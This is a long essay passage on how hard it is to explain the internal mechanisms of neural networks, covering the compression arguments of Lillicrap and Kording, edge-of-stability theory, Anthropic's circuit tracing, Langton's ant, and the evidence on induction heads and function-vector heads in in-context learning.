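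A full record of training is only full observation extended over time. Someone with 143,000 copies of the weights instead of one still has to work out which changes mattered. Outsiders rarely get even a few copies, as Saphra told Quanta Magazine. The fourth premise is therefore true only in a limited sense. Researchers with the records don't have to reconstruct what happened during training, but they still have to explain it.

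### What evolution does for biologists

Evolutionary history often helps biologists, though the premise also assumes that it only makes things harder. It helps because related species inherit the same parts. In 1995 researchers put a mouse gene that is necessary for normal eyes into fruit flies and activated it in the wrong places. The flies grew extra fly eyes on their legs and wings. Studying genes in the worm *C. elegans* has likewise taught biologists a good deal about how human cells die, because humans have related genes that do similar jobs.

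Brain regions are conserved too. The substantia nigra, a cluster of cells deep in the brain that helps control movement, is in the same place in everyone, and other vertebrates have a counterpart. A neurologist who learns what it does in one patient learns something about every patient. But if Google had used a different random seed to train the network that contains Olah's car detector, the neuron in the detector's place would probably do something else.

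Some people therefore argue that brains are more modular than networks, and in this respect easier to explain. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work to receive an electric current in certain regions of their brains. Their electrodes could not pick out single cells, but the regions were large enough to hit and were in similar places from rat to rat. Researchers later found similar effects in many other vertebrates, including humans. Brains may have become modular partly because long connections take up space and energy, whereas training usually doesn't penalize connections between distant parts of a network.

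This is a reasonable argument for location, but not for mechanism. Researchers can also now run experiments on language models that are comparable to the rat experiments. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and amplifying it made the model keep bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Unlike biologists, though, network researchers mostly lack a map that still works for the next specimen.

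Networks do have some regularities of this kind. According to Biderman and colleagues, a 2024 study of circuits across checkpoints and model sizes found that the high-level mechanisms were consistent, though the components that carried them out could differ. A researcher who has explained a mechanism in one model may therefore know to look for it in another, but may still have to search for the components that carry it out.

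### Specimens that go out of date

The worm has barely changed since Sydney Brenner began working on it in the 1960s. Laboratories keep its standard strain in freezers, so researchers who measure a neuron today can add the result to decades of earlier work. But AI developers replace their models every few months. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024 and retired it in 2025. Amodei reports that the company found more than 30 million features in it, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. Most of what Anthropic's researchers learned about particular features in Claude 3 Sonnet did not apply directly to later models, whose weights came from different training runs.

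Thompson's circuit had a similar problem. It depended on physical properties that other chips did not share, and the manufacturer discontinued the series he used soon after his experiments.

A digital network is easier to preserve, since anyone with a copy of the file can keep it indefinitely. Gong and colleagues were still studying GPT-2 small in 2026, seven years after its release. Researchers can study an old model patiently, as biologists study the worm, but hardly anyone still uses that model for anything else. If they study the latest model instead, people may lose interest in a puzzle before anyone solves it. Comparing explanation lags only for solved puzzles would omit such cases and make research on networks look faster than it is.

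### Models built to be easier to explain

People can also design the next network to be easier to explain, which biologists can do with organisms only to a small extent. In 2016 researchers built a bacterium with just 473 genes by removing those it could do without, and they still didn't know what 149 of the remaining genes did.

In 2025 researchers at OpenAI trained small language models in which they forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. One model had to close a quotation in a piece of computer code with the same type of mark that opened it, single or double. The researchers found that a small circuit does this. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end. Across a set of simple tasks,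 circuits in these sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The researchers estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability. At that rate, a sparse counterpart to a model that cost $500 million to train would cost at least $50 billion. The researchers also had difficulty keeping the circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

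It can be much cheaper to give just one part an intended role. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a component whose job is to copy words from earlier in the text. For each prediction, the ordinary part of the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the new component gives probabilities only to words that have already appeared. The model combines them as

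p = (1 − λ) × p(ordinary) + λ × p(copy)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates afresh each time. If the ordinary part gives "Mary" a probability of 0.1, the copying component gives it 0.9, and λ is 0.8, the combined probability is 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74. Of this, 0.72 came from the copying component, and a researcher can also see which earlier words it pointed to.

Ordinary language models use attention heads called induction heads for much of this copying. In a test with a short random sequence repeated once, Godey and Artzi counted 4 induction heads in the new models and 13 to 15 in ordinary ones. The extra component added about 3 percent to the computation required by their largest models, which had 1.7 billion weights, and the new models predicted text better than the ordinary ones. Nobody has yet reported whether this holds for much larger models.

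Godey and Artzi wanted better performance and do not claim to have made the models easier to explain. Their results also show that a part built for one role can have other effects. The new models got better even at predicting words they did not copy. When Godey and Artzi stopped the copying component from influencing how training adjusted the rest of the network, most of the benefit disappeared. The component therefore helped mainly by improving the training of the other parts, which a researcher who knew only its intended role would have missed.

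Redesign also does not by itself explain strange behaviour already reported in ordinary models. A more legible model can help only if it behaves the same way for the same reason. The OpenAI researchers have begun to test ways of linking the parts of a sparse model to those of an ordinary one, but their results are preliminary. Redesign is more likely to shorten the explanation lag for future models, provided that developers are willing to pay for it.

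## Complexity and whether a short explanation exists

The OpenAI researchers made their sparse models easier to explain by giving them few connections. Ordinary networks have far more, and perhaps no explanation of such a network is short enough for a person to follow. In that case, the explanation lag would never end, however long researchers spent reading, ablating and rerunning the network.

### Three rules for tic-tac-toe

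Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, make this objection in three steps.

1. People understand a system in a meaningful sense only if they have a compact description of it.
2. A network that performs as well as people at a broad range of tasks gets most of its competence from the world, through its training data, and the world does not compress.
3. So people can understand the recipe for such a network, which fits on a few pages, but perhaps not the trained weights.

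They illustrate the first step with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows just three rules never loses. In Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge who is winning. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that if a game lasts 800 moves with 100 reasonable options at each, the number of plausible games is

100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰

A rule that eliminates half of 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities makes little progress, because 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹ remain. Some think that good play in Go depends on a very long list of rules, and that someone who learns the most important few still lacks much of what a strong player knows. People have long tried to condense Go into instructional books, mostly without success.

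The number of possible Go games is, by itself, weak evidence that Go has no short winning strategy. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. A hundred piles of up to a hundred matches can be in about 10²⁰⁰ different states, but the winning strategy fits in one sentence: write the pile sizes in binary and always leave an even number of 1s in every column. Better evidence about Go is that many people have looked for a short strategy and haven't found one.

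For the second step, Lillicrap and Kording use the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. Nobody could deduce these facts from a general principle, and people know similar things about roughly 30,000 kinds of object. Networks that sort photographs into categories have to store such facts too. Researchers who tried to shrink these networks could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody could understand even the shrunken versions. People do have good compact models of simpler tasks, such as the reflex that keeps our eyes steady when we turn our heads.

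Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn what each line does. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise neuroscientists to focus less on how the brain works and more on how it learns to work.

### What has to be short

Philosophers have questioned the link between understanding and short descriptions. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, point out that Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's records of the planets to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by copying them in shorthand, without learning anything about planets. On their account, people understand something when they have a mental model of how its parts depend on each other. The model makes a short description possible because people don't have to store what they can predict. Queloz and Beckmann think people want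 explanations as short as Kepler's partly because experts have to show others that they understand and pass their understanding on.

Those social reasons apply to the explanation lag because it ends only when other researchers accept an explanation. Someone who had worked on one network for ten years might predict its behaviour well, as a gamekeeper can predict deer, but be unable to explain how they do it. So the first step is roughly right for present purposes, even if compression and understanding are different things.

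The argument is weaker when extended from what a network has learned to how it works. A telephone directory hardly compresses, because one person's number can't be predicted from another's, but a child can learn in a minute how to look up a number. Similarly, what a network has learned about balloons may be just as hard to compress, while its way of storing and retrieving such facts is simple. If the world does not compress, no short description can reproduce everything the network does, but its mechanisms may still be easy to describe.

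Most puzzles also concern one behaviour rather than a whole network. The researcher with the mole network used forty neurons to explain the effect of rulers, and it made no difference whether the rest of the network had a short description. Lillicrap and Kording ask for much more, a description that would let programmers write a powerful network directly, without training it. They wrote in 2019 that no one familiar with the available methods would claim to understand GPT-2 well. Researchers have since explained how its smallest version copies names, but nobody could rebuild the model from that explanation.

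### Brains are vast too

Lillicrap and Kording write that understanding a network trained on photographs must be "arbitrarily easier" than understanding a human brain, because researchers have full access to the network. They allow that brains might be easier to understand if they are strongly modular, roughly linear or very noisy.

Size gives no reason to expect brains to be easier to explain than artificial networks. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, by common estimates, at least a hundred trillion connections, several hundred times the number of weights in GPT-3. The instructions for building a brain are probably also longer than those for a network. Lillicrap and Kording put the upper limit for the information in human DNA at about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes, though much of it is redundant or unrelated to the brain. The code that defines a network takes up a few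 kilobytes.

Anyone who thinks networks are too complicated to explain should therefore think the same of brains. Complexity is a reason to doubt that people will explain large networks soon, but not to think they will explain brains first.

### Laws about averages

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful. They agree that the obstacle is complexity rather than lack of access, but they think the complexity hides regularities. Most of these appear in aggregate quantities, which researchers calculate from many weights or many examples. Similarly, physicists can predict the pressure of a gas from its volume and temperature, even though they cannot follow every molecule.

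A language model's error, for example, falls along a smooth curve as developers add weights, data or computing power. Developers use these curves to plan training runs, although nobody can yet calculate a curve's steepness from first principles. Simon and colleagues also think the world has more structure than a list of facts about balloons suggests. Word frequencies follow much the same pattern in many languages, and networks with different designs often learn similar internal representations, though the degree of similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

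Lillicrap and Kording had rejected the comparison with gases for brains. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of an animal's whole life. The same may be true of the neurons in a trained network. But the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Simon and colleagues use the comparison mainly for the training process, which is part of what Lillicrap and Kording expected people to understand.

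Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that theorists who study networks have an advantage over physicists. A physicist's equations may misdescribe the world, but a network consists entirely of mathematics and code, so only its complexity stops people from predicting what it will do. However, Nguyen finds that most known regularities in networks hold only in closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity describes both a falling apple and the Moon's orbit.

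### The edge of stability

Simon and colleagues describe one regularity that researchers have largely explained. It involves the step size η, a number that researchers choose before training and that determines how far each step shifts the weights. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its error forms a valley whose lowest point is at w = 0:

L(w) = ½cw²

The number c is the curvature, and the larger it is, the steeper the sides of the valley. At w the slope is cw. Gradient descent, the basic training rule, subtracts η times the slope, so the new weight is

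w − ηcw = (1 − ηc)w

Every step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηc. The weight approaches the bottom of the valley only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, and for a positive curvature that means

c < 2/η

With a step size of 0.1, the threshold is 20.

| Curvature | Factor | What the weight does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | Halves its distance from the bottom at each step |
| 15 | −0.5 | Jumps across the valley and lands half as far away |
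| 20 | −1 | Jumps back and forth at the same distance for ever |
| 22 | −1.2 | Jumps back and forth, further each time |

A real network has far more weights, and its error can curve gently in one direction and sharply in another. The largest of these curvatures is called the sharpness. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and others trained several kinds of network on small pictures, using all the training data at every step. They reported that the sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stayed there. Judging by the table, training should have diverged, but the error kept falling over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

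The simple valley cannot explain why the networks survive, because its curvature never changes. In 2022 Damian and others found the missing part, which a network with two weights can illustrate. Let the curvature along w depend on a second weight v:

L(w, v) = ½c(v)w²

The slope in the direction of v is ½c′(v)w², where c′(v) is the rate at which the curvature grows with v. Once the curvature exceeds 2/η, w jumps back and forth across the valley, further each time. Because w² is positive on both sides, every jump pushes v towards lower curvature. When the curvature has fallen below 2/η, the jumps shrink and the push weakens, so whatever was raising the curvature can raise it again.

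Explaining the plateau took about a year, or four counting from an earlier sign of the pattern in 2018. Later work by Cohen and others closely predicts the path of the weights. But according to Simon and colleagues, nobody can yet explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks. The theory is also most complete for training that uses all the data at every step, whereas developers of large models use small batches and more elaborate training rules.

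### What the averages leave out

Sharpness is a single number for a whole network. If the hospital trained one mole network on photographs with rulers and another on photographs without them, the sharpness might settle near 2/η in both, even though only the first would respond to rulers. Accuracy is also a single number, averaged over all the pictures. Summers and Dinneen's networks were about equally accurate but disagreed on one in ten pictures.

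Simon and colleagues accept this limit and expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They look to mechanistic interpretability, the field Olah helped found, to explain features and circuits. They compare that field to biology and their own work to physics.

Aggregate laws can therefore shorten the lag for some puzzles but not others. The edge of stability may explain why a model's error jumps up and down during training, but it will not explain why a ruler in a photo makes a model classify a mole as malignant.

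### One prompt in four

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how often they could explain a particular answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a large commercial model the company released in 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. For a given prompt, the researchers trace which features influence which others on the way to the answer. They then change the corresponding activations in the original model to see whether it behaves as the trace predicts.

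In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model used a direct connection from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route through Texas.

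Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When it worked, a trained researcher could spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually had the overall picture within one to two hours, though experiments to confirm it could take longer. Even then, the account covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The researchers concluded that a faithful description would apparently require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

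These figures are rough. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, so the one-quarter figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the method explains. The one to two hours exclude training the substitute and the years spent inventing the method. The method also doesn't explain why the attention heads attend where they do.

Still, the researchers had equally good access to the model for every prompt, so differences in access cannot explain why they succeeded on some and failed on others. Either the tools missed something or some answers have no simple explanation, and it is often hard to tell which. For example, the model sometimes seemed to plan the ending of a rhyming couplet. In about half of the poems they examined, the researchers found features for a possible rhyme that were active before the second line began. In the other half, the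 model may not have planned ahead, or the substitute may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

The clearest change since then is that more people can use the method, because Anthropic released software in May 2025 for tracing models with published weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Work in 2026 has made partial progress. Ahmad and colleagues found a one-line formula that fits most of the components they studied in self-repair, the kind of compact description that sceptics doubted. But in April 2026 Simon and colleagues still called mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on simple laws. They also reported a split between researchers who want a full explanation of networks and others who mainly want to fix particular problems.

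### Langton's ant

A very small system can still be hard to explain. In 1986 Christopher Langton described an imaginary ant that walks on an endless grid of white and black squares and follows two rules.

- On a white square, turn right. On a black square, turn left.
- Change the colour of the square and move one square forward.

People who study Langton's ant have every advantage that network researchers have. They can see and change every square and repeat a run exactly, and they have no history to reconstruct. Langton also specified the ant's whole mechanism, an advantage that network researchers lack.

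On an all-white grid, the ant draws symmetrical patterns for about 500 steps, then wanders with no apparent order until about step 10,000. After that it repeats a 104-step cycle forever, moving away diagonally and leaving a regular trail called the highway. In simulations, the ant has built a highway from every tested starting pattern with a finite number of black squares. Etse (2026), in *How Long Can The Escaping Ant Be Confined?*, confirms that nobody has proved it always will, forty years after Langton described the ant.

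Mathematicians have proved a weaker result, which Etse credits to Troubetzkoy, that the ant eventually leaves any finite area. If it stayed in one forever, it would at some point start visiting only squares that it keeps returning to. Among these squares, the rightmost one in the highest row is a corner, because the ant no longer visits the square above it or the one to its right. The ant turns at every step, so its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical, and it enters a given square either always horizontally or always vertically. If it enters the corner horizontally, it must come from the left and leave downwards, which is a right turn. This visit changes the corner's colour, so the next time the ant arrives from the left, it turns left and goes up to a square it was supposed never to visit again. If it enters the corner vertically, the same reasoning shows that it eventually leaves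 to the right, where it was also supposed never to go again.

This proof explains in one paragraph why the ant keeps escaping, but it doesn't rule out an ant that wanders further and further without ever building a highway. Etse has now shown that the ant must leave an area of d squares within 2ᵈ steps, because the colours of the whole area never return to an earlier pattern while the ant stays inside. For a chessboard, that limit is about 18 quintillion steps. A better argument for square areas with n squares on each side reduces the limit to (n + 1)!, which is 362,880 steps for a chessboard.

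Other results suggest that a general explanation will be hard to find. Gajardo, Moreira and Goles showed that the ant's path can carry out any computation, given the right starting colours, and that no algorithm can answer every question about where it goes. Their result leaves open whether the ant always builds a highway from a finite pattern. If it does, we could run it until the highway begins and calculate the rest, so the unanswerable questions would all concern infinite patterns. In *Sideways on the highways*, Lutfalla (2025) studied ants that follow similar rules on grids with more than two colours. Two of them build highways from some finite patterns but not from others. A proof that the original ant always builds a highway must therefore use some property that those two lack.

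The ant shows that observation, intervention and exact reruns do not guarantee a quick explanation, even when a person specified every rule. But it is an unusually hard test, because the open question covers infinitely many starting patterns. For any one pattern that has led to a highway, a student can go through the 104 steps and see why they repeat. Many puzzles about networks are similarly limited to one network and one behaviour, such as the effect of rulers on the mole network. The ant also has no company paying teams of researchers to study it.

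### Irreducible processes and coincidences

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find out what it will do than to run it. He thinks such processes are common, even among systems with very simple rules. The first 10,000 steps of Langton's ant may be irreducible, and hash functions seem to be too. If much of what a network does is irreducible, researchers can describe each step but can't predict the result faster than by running the network.

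The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed a more encouraging conjecture. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that when an outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The conjecture concerns programs, made of simple logic gates, that scramble a string of bits without giving two inputs the same output.

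Take a program of this kind that works on 30 bits. About a million of its possible inputs end in ten zeros. If the scrambling is effectively random, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. The chance that none does is about

(1 − 1/1,024)¹·⁰⁴⁸·⁵⁷⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵

where the exponent is 1,048,576, the exact number of inputs. If somebody finds a program for which none does, it would be very strange if there were no reason. The conjecture says that one fast checking procedure can recognise such reasons. Every program with the property has a short hint that makes the checker accept it, and at least 99 percent of random programs have no such hint. Nobody has proved this.

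Wolfram's idea and the conjecture can both be true. Running every step may be the quickest way to learn where the ant will be at step 5,000, but there may still be a reason why it always ends up on a highway. A network that labels new photographs correctly also does something that random weights would almost never do, so by Gowers's principle there should be a reason for its success.

But even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees less than Lillicrap and Kording want. "Short" means that the hint grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size, so the hint can be longer than the program itself. Nobody could read a hint that long for a network with 175 billion weights. The conjecture also guarantees only that the hint exists, and finding it may be infeasible, as finding the smallest circuit in a network can be.

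A short explanation could also depend on ideas that people cannot grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a model relies on but nobody can translate into human terms. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if such concepts are rare or unimportant, and they turn this into a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form says that people can understand most of the important behaviour of systems like these. They give no argument for it and ask others to prove or refute it. The prompts that Anthropic's researchers managed to trace are modest evidence for it, since the features involved stood for things like Texas and state capitals. The prompts the researchers could not trace might involve alien concepts, or familiar ones that the tools missed.

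## Induction heads: how quickly they were found and what they explain

If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, a language model will often translate that word too, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is a good case for measuring an explanation lag because we know when it was first reported and when a proposed mechanism was discovered. The proposed mechanism depends on induction heads, the copying heads whose function Godey and Artzi partly moved into a separate component.

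### Copying in two steps

Suppose a model has read "blue fox ran blue", with each word as one token, and has to predict the next word. A previous-token head in an early layer records at each position which token came before it.

| Position | Token | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none |
| 2 | fox | after "blue" |
| 3 | ran | after "fox" |
| 4 | blue | after "ran" |

Then an induction head in a later layer compares the current token, "blue", with the marks. Position 2 has the matching mark, so the head attends there and copies its token, which raises the score for "fox". The same two steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

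The marks are necessary because a head determines where to attend by comparing the information at two positions. Without its mark, position 2 contains only "fox", which doesn't match "blue". A one-layer transformer therefore can't form an induction head, because it has no earlier head to add the marks.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that repeats. The model cannot have memorised such a sequence, so any success on the second pass must come from the first. Researchers measure the error on each token, also called the loss, as

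loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. If someone draws the tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model can do better on the first pass, on average, than p = 1/50,000, which is a loss of about 10.8 nats. On the second pass, an induction head can identify every token after the first. If it raises p to 0.99, the loss falls to 0.01.

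Real models come fairly close to this. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained an ordinary model with a billion weights and tested it on repeated sequences of 25 random tokens. After 5,000 training steps it predicted the last token correctly 93.7 percent of the time.

Not every model produces this behaviour with the same two steps. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that an earlier head finds where the current token occurred before and passes on that position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Someone who had explained only the version with marks would have the wrong mechanism for GPT-2.

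### When the clock starts

OpenAI's researchers noted in-context learning in GPT-2 in 2019. The ability became famous in May 2020 with GPT-3, which could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads in December 2021, and in March 2022 Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. The lag between noticing in-context learning and explaining it depends on which dates one chooses and whether the 2022 proposal counts as the explanation.

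| End of the lag | Starting from GPT-2 | Starting from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads described (December 2021) | Nearly 3 years | 1 year 7 months |
| Heads proposed as the main mechanism (March 2022) | About 3 years | 1 year 10 months |
| Evidence that other heads matter more for learning from examples (February 2025) | About 6 years | 4 years 9 months |

For much of the time before December 2021, few people were looking for the mechanism. Researchers who studied the inner workings of networks had mostly worked on networks that process images. The shorter figures may therefore reflect when people turned to language models more than how hard the mechanism was to find.

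The order of discovery also makes this case unusual. Anthropic's researchers found the heads while taking apart models made only of one or two layers of attention heads, which were simple enough to work out from the weights. They were not looking for the cause of in-context learning. Olah had noticed a bump in the training curve of a two-layer model. He suggested checking which predictions changed most across the bump, and made the connection to in-context learning. Because the researchers had the mechanism before they proposed it as the answer to a larger puzzle, we can learn little from this case about how long people would take to solve a puzzle they had chosen in advance.

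### The evidence of 2022

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, from toy models with one layer to one with 40 layers and 13 billion weights. They did not measure in-context learning by giving the models tasks with examples. They measured how much easier a model finds it to predict tokens late in a text than early ones:

gain = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

In every model with more than one layer, the gain rose abruptly early in training, from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model typically assigns the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

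Induction heads formed during the same period of training. One-layer models did not form them and showed little of the improvement. The changes in individual predictions also fitted the mechanism. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, one model became much better at finishing "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

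But two things can appear together without one causing the other. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that other heads that work in combination might form in the same window, especially in large models, which have room for more of them. They also had only one training run per model, and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order.

They therefore changed the architecture. Each position in a transformer has a key, which is the information that heads compare with the current token. In the altered models, each head could use a blend:

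new key = s × (key of this position) + (1 − s) × (key of the position before)

The value of s, a number between 0 and 1, was learned in training. In "blue fox ran blue", the position of "fox" could now match the final "blue" without help from an earlier head. If induction heads cause the gain, one-layer models should have shown it after this change, and they did. Two-layer models showed it earlier than before. This is better evidence than the coincidence in timing, though it mainly shows that induction heads are enough to produce the gain. Large models might also use something else.

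The most direct evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small models made only of attention heads, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all of the gain from context. Removing most other heads increased the measured gain, because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more left to learn from the context.

The researchers ran all of these ablations on small models, using 10,000 texts for each one and repeating them for every checkpoint. They estimated that the compute needed for a full set grows with the number of weights N as N¹·³³, so a model a thousand times larger would need about ten thousand times as much. Anthropic had the weights of its large models and could have removed any one head from them, perhaps with very little compute, but ablating every head at every stage of training would have taken far more.

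For large models, Olsson and colleagues offered examples instead. In the 13-billion-weight model, a head that copies random sequences also helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier sentence that should come next. Another head matched lines of the same type, such as a month followed by an animal. At "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird", and over a range of similar problems about 65 percent of its attention went to the correct positions. These heads might use the same matching and copying steps on meanings instead of exact tokens, but the researchers could not confirm this from the weights.

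They graded their own evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small models with attention heads only | Small models that also have ordinary neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tested how complete the account of the mechanism was. In comments published with the paper, he describes replacing the attention of each head in a two-layer model with a simple rule. For the previous-token head, the rule of always attending to the previous token recovered 99 percent of what the model lost when he ablated the head. For the induction head, a rule based on exact matches recovered about 65 percent, and also matching the last two tokens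 added another 10 percentage points. About a quarter of what the induction head contributed did not fit the standard description, even in a tiny model.

### Which steps needed full access

People discovered in-context learning without looking inside a model, and anyone who could type a prompt could have done the same. Measuring the gain requires only the probabilities a model gives to each token. All the evidence connecting the gain to induction heads required more access. The researchers read weights to work out the mechanism and activations to find the heads in larger models. They used up to 200 checkpoints per model to date the abrupt change and had to train new models to test the altered keys.

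This access greatly sped up the work. A neuroscientist can't give an animal's brain a slightly different wiring rule, let it develop again and see whether an ability now appears earlier. Small open models have also made induction heads easy to find again. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) reproduced them and several other known findings in a family of public models, using a single graphics chip.

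But access did not help Olsson and colleagues choose what to measure. They preferred the gain to performance on particular tasks because it was more general, but warned that it does not isolate specific behaviours. Their own results suggested that this limitation mattered. After the abrupt change, the gain was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-weight model, even though in-context learning had excited people because large models were much better at it. They listed the constant gain among their unexplained curiosities, and found that large models get most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins.

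### Function-vector heads

In 2023 two groups independently described another way models learn from a prompt. Certain heads produce activations that represent the task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding these activations, called a function vector, to a model's computation can make it do the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared how much the two kinds of head matter in 12 public models with 70 million to 7 billion weights (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*). They gave every head two scores. The induction score is the share of the head's attention that goes to the right place on a repeated random sequence. For the function-vector score, they recorded the head's average activation on prompts with ten correct examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated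 the task, inserted the saved activation, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 percent for both induction and function-vector scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But the scores were correlated, and in most models the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90 percent of all heads. Someone who removes the 10 percent of heads with the highest induction scores will therefore probably remove many function-vector heads too, and may blame the damage on the loss of copying.

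Yin and Steinhardt avoided this with what they call ablation with exclusion. They spared the top 2 percent of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and spared the top induction heads when removing function-vector heads. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

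Measuring the gain between the 50th and 500th tokens instead changed the result. In all but the smaller models, removing induction heads now did more damage than removing function-vector heads. The earlier ablations were also correct, but they tested a different ability.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models, and its comparison of the damage at different positions in a text suggests why the two measures disagree. Losing function-vector heads hurts predictions from early on by a roughly constant amount, while losing induction heads does more damage as the text gets longer. Suppose that removing a function-vector head raises the loss by 0.2 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token. The model has become worse at both, but the gain from the 50th to the 500th is unchanged.

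Short training runs may also have kept researchers from finding function-vector heads in 2022. Yin and Steinhardt found that in the Pythia models, induction heads emerge around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. At about two million tokens per step, those points come after roughly 2 billion and 34 billion tokens. The small models on which Olsson and colleagues did their ablations were trained on only 10 billion. If the timing is similar across models, function-vector heads had not yet formed in any of those small models.

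Ablation with exclusion is also limited because it spares the heads that score highly on both measures. It shows that models can do without their purer induction heads, but the overlapping heads may still copy. Backup heads might hide the effect of an ablation, although Yin and Steinhardt removed up to a fifth of all heads.

### Heads that change their role

Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They speculated that learning to copy helps the model develop a more effective mechanism, which then replaces copying. Alternatively, such heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention is divided. Yin and Steinhardt thought this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction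 scores was still very harmful.

Naomi Saphra's advice to study how a part developed seems apt here, since nobody could have seen the heads change roles by studying only the finished model. But watching heads change doesn't show that function-vector heads need induction heads to develop. Şahin and colleagues tested this by training a model so that copying would do little to reduce its error. Whenever a pair of tokens had already occurred in the text, they left the second token of the repeat out of the error calculation, which excluded 31.7 percent of tokens.

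After 5,000 steps, the altered model completed only 13.3 percent of the repeated random sequences, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model. A third model, for which the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random, completed 93.5 percent, so the loss of training material did not cause the drop. In full-length training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached an induction score above 80 percent, but only one head in the altered model did, and the altered model never went through the abrupt change.

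The altered model could still learn from examples. Şahin and colleagues gave it 34 tasks whose answers a model must produce from its own knowledge, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt". It averaged 19.5 percent, against 20.6 for the ordinary model. In some of these tasks, the right answer appears among the examples in the prompt, where a model can copy it. When such prompts were excluded, the altered model did better than the ordinary one, with 22.1 percent against 15.1. The altered model still developed function-vector heads, and they still mattered for these tasks.

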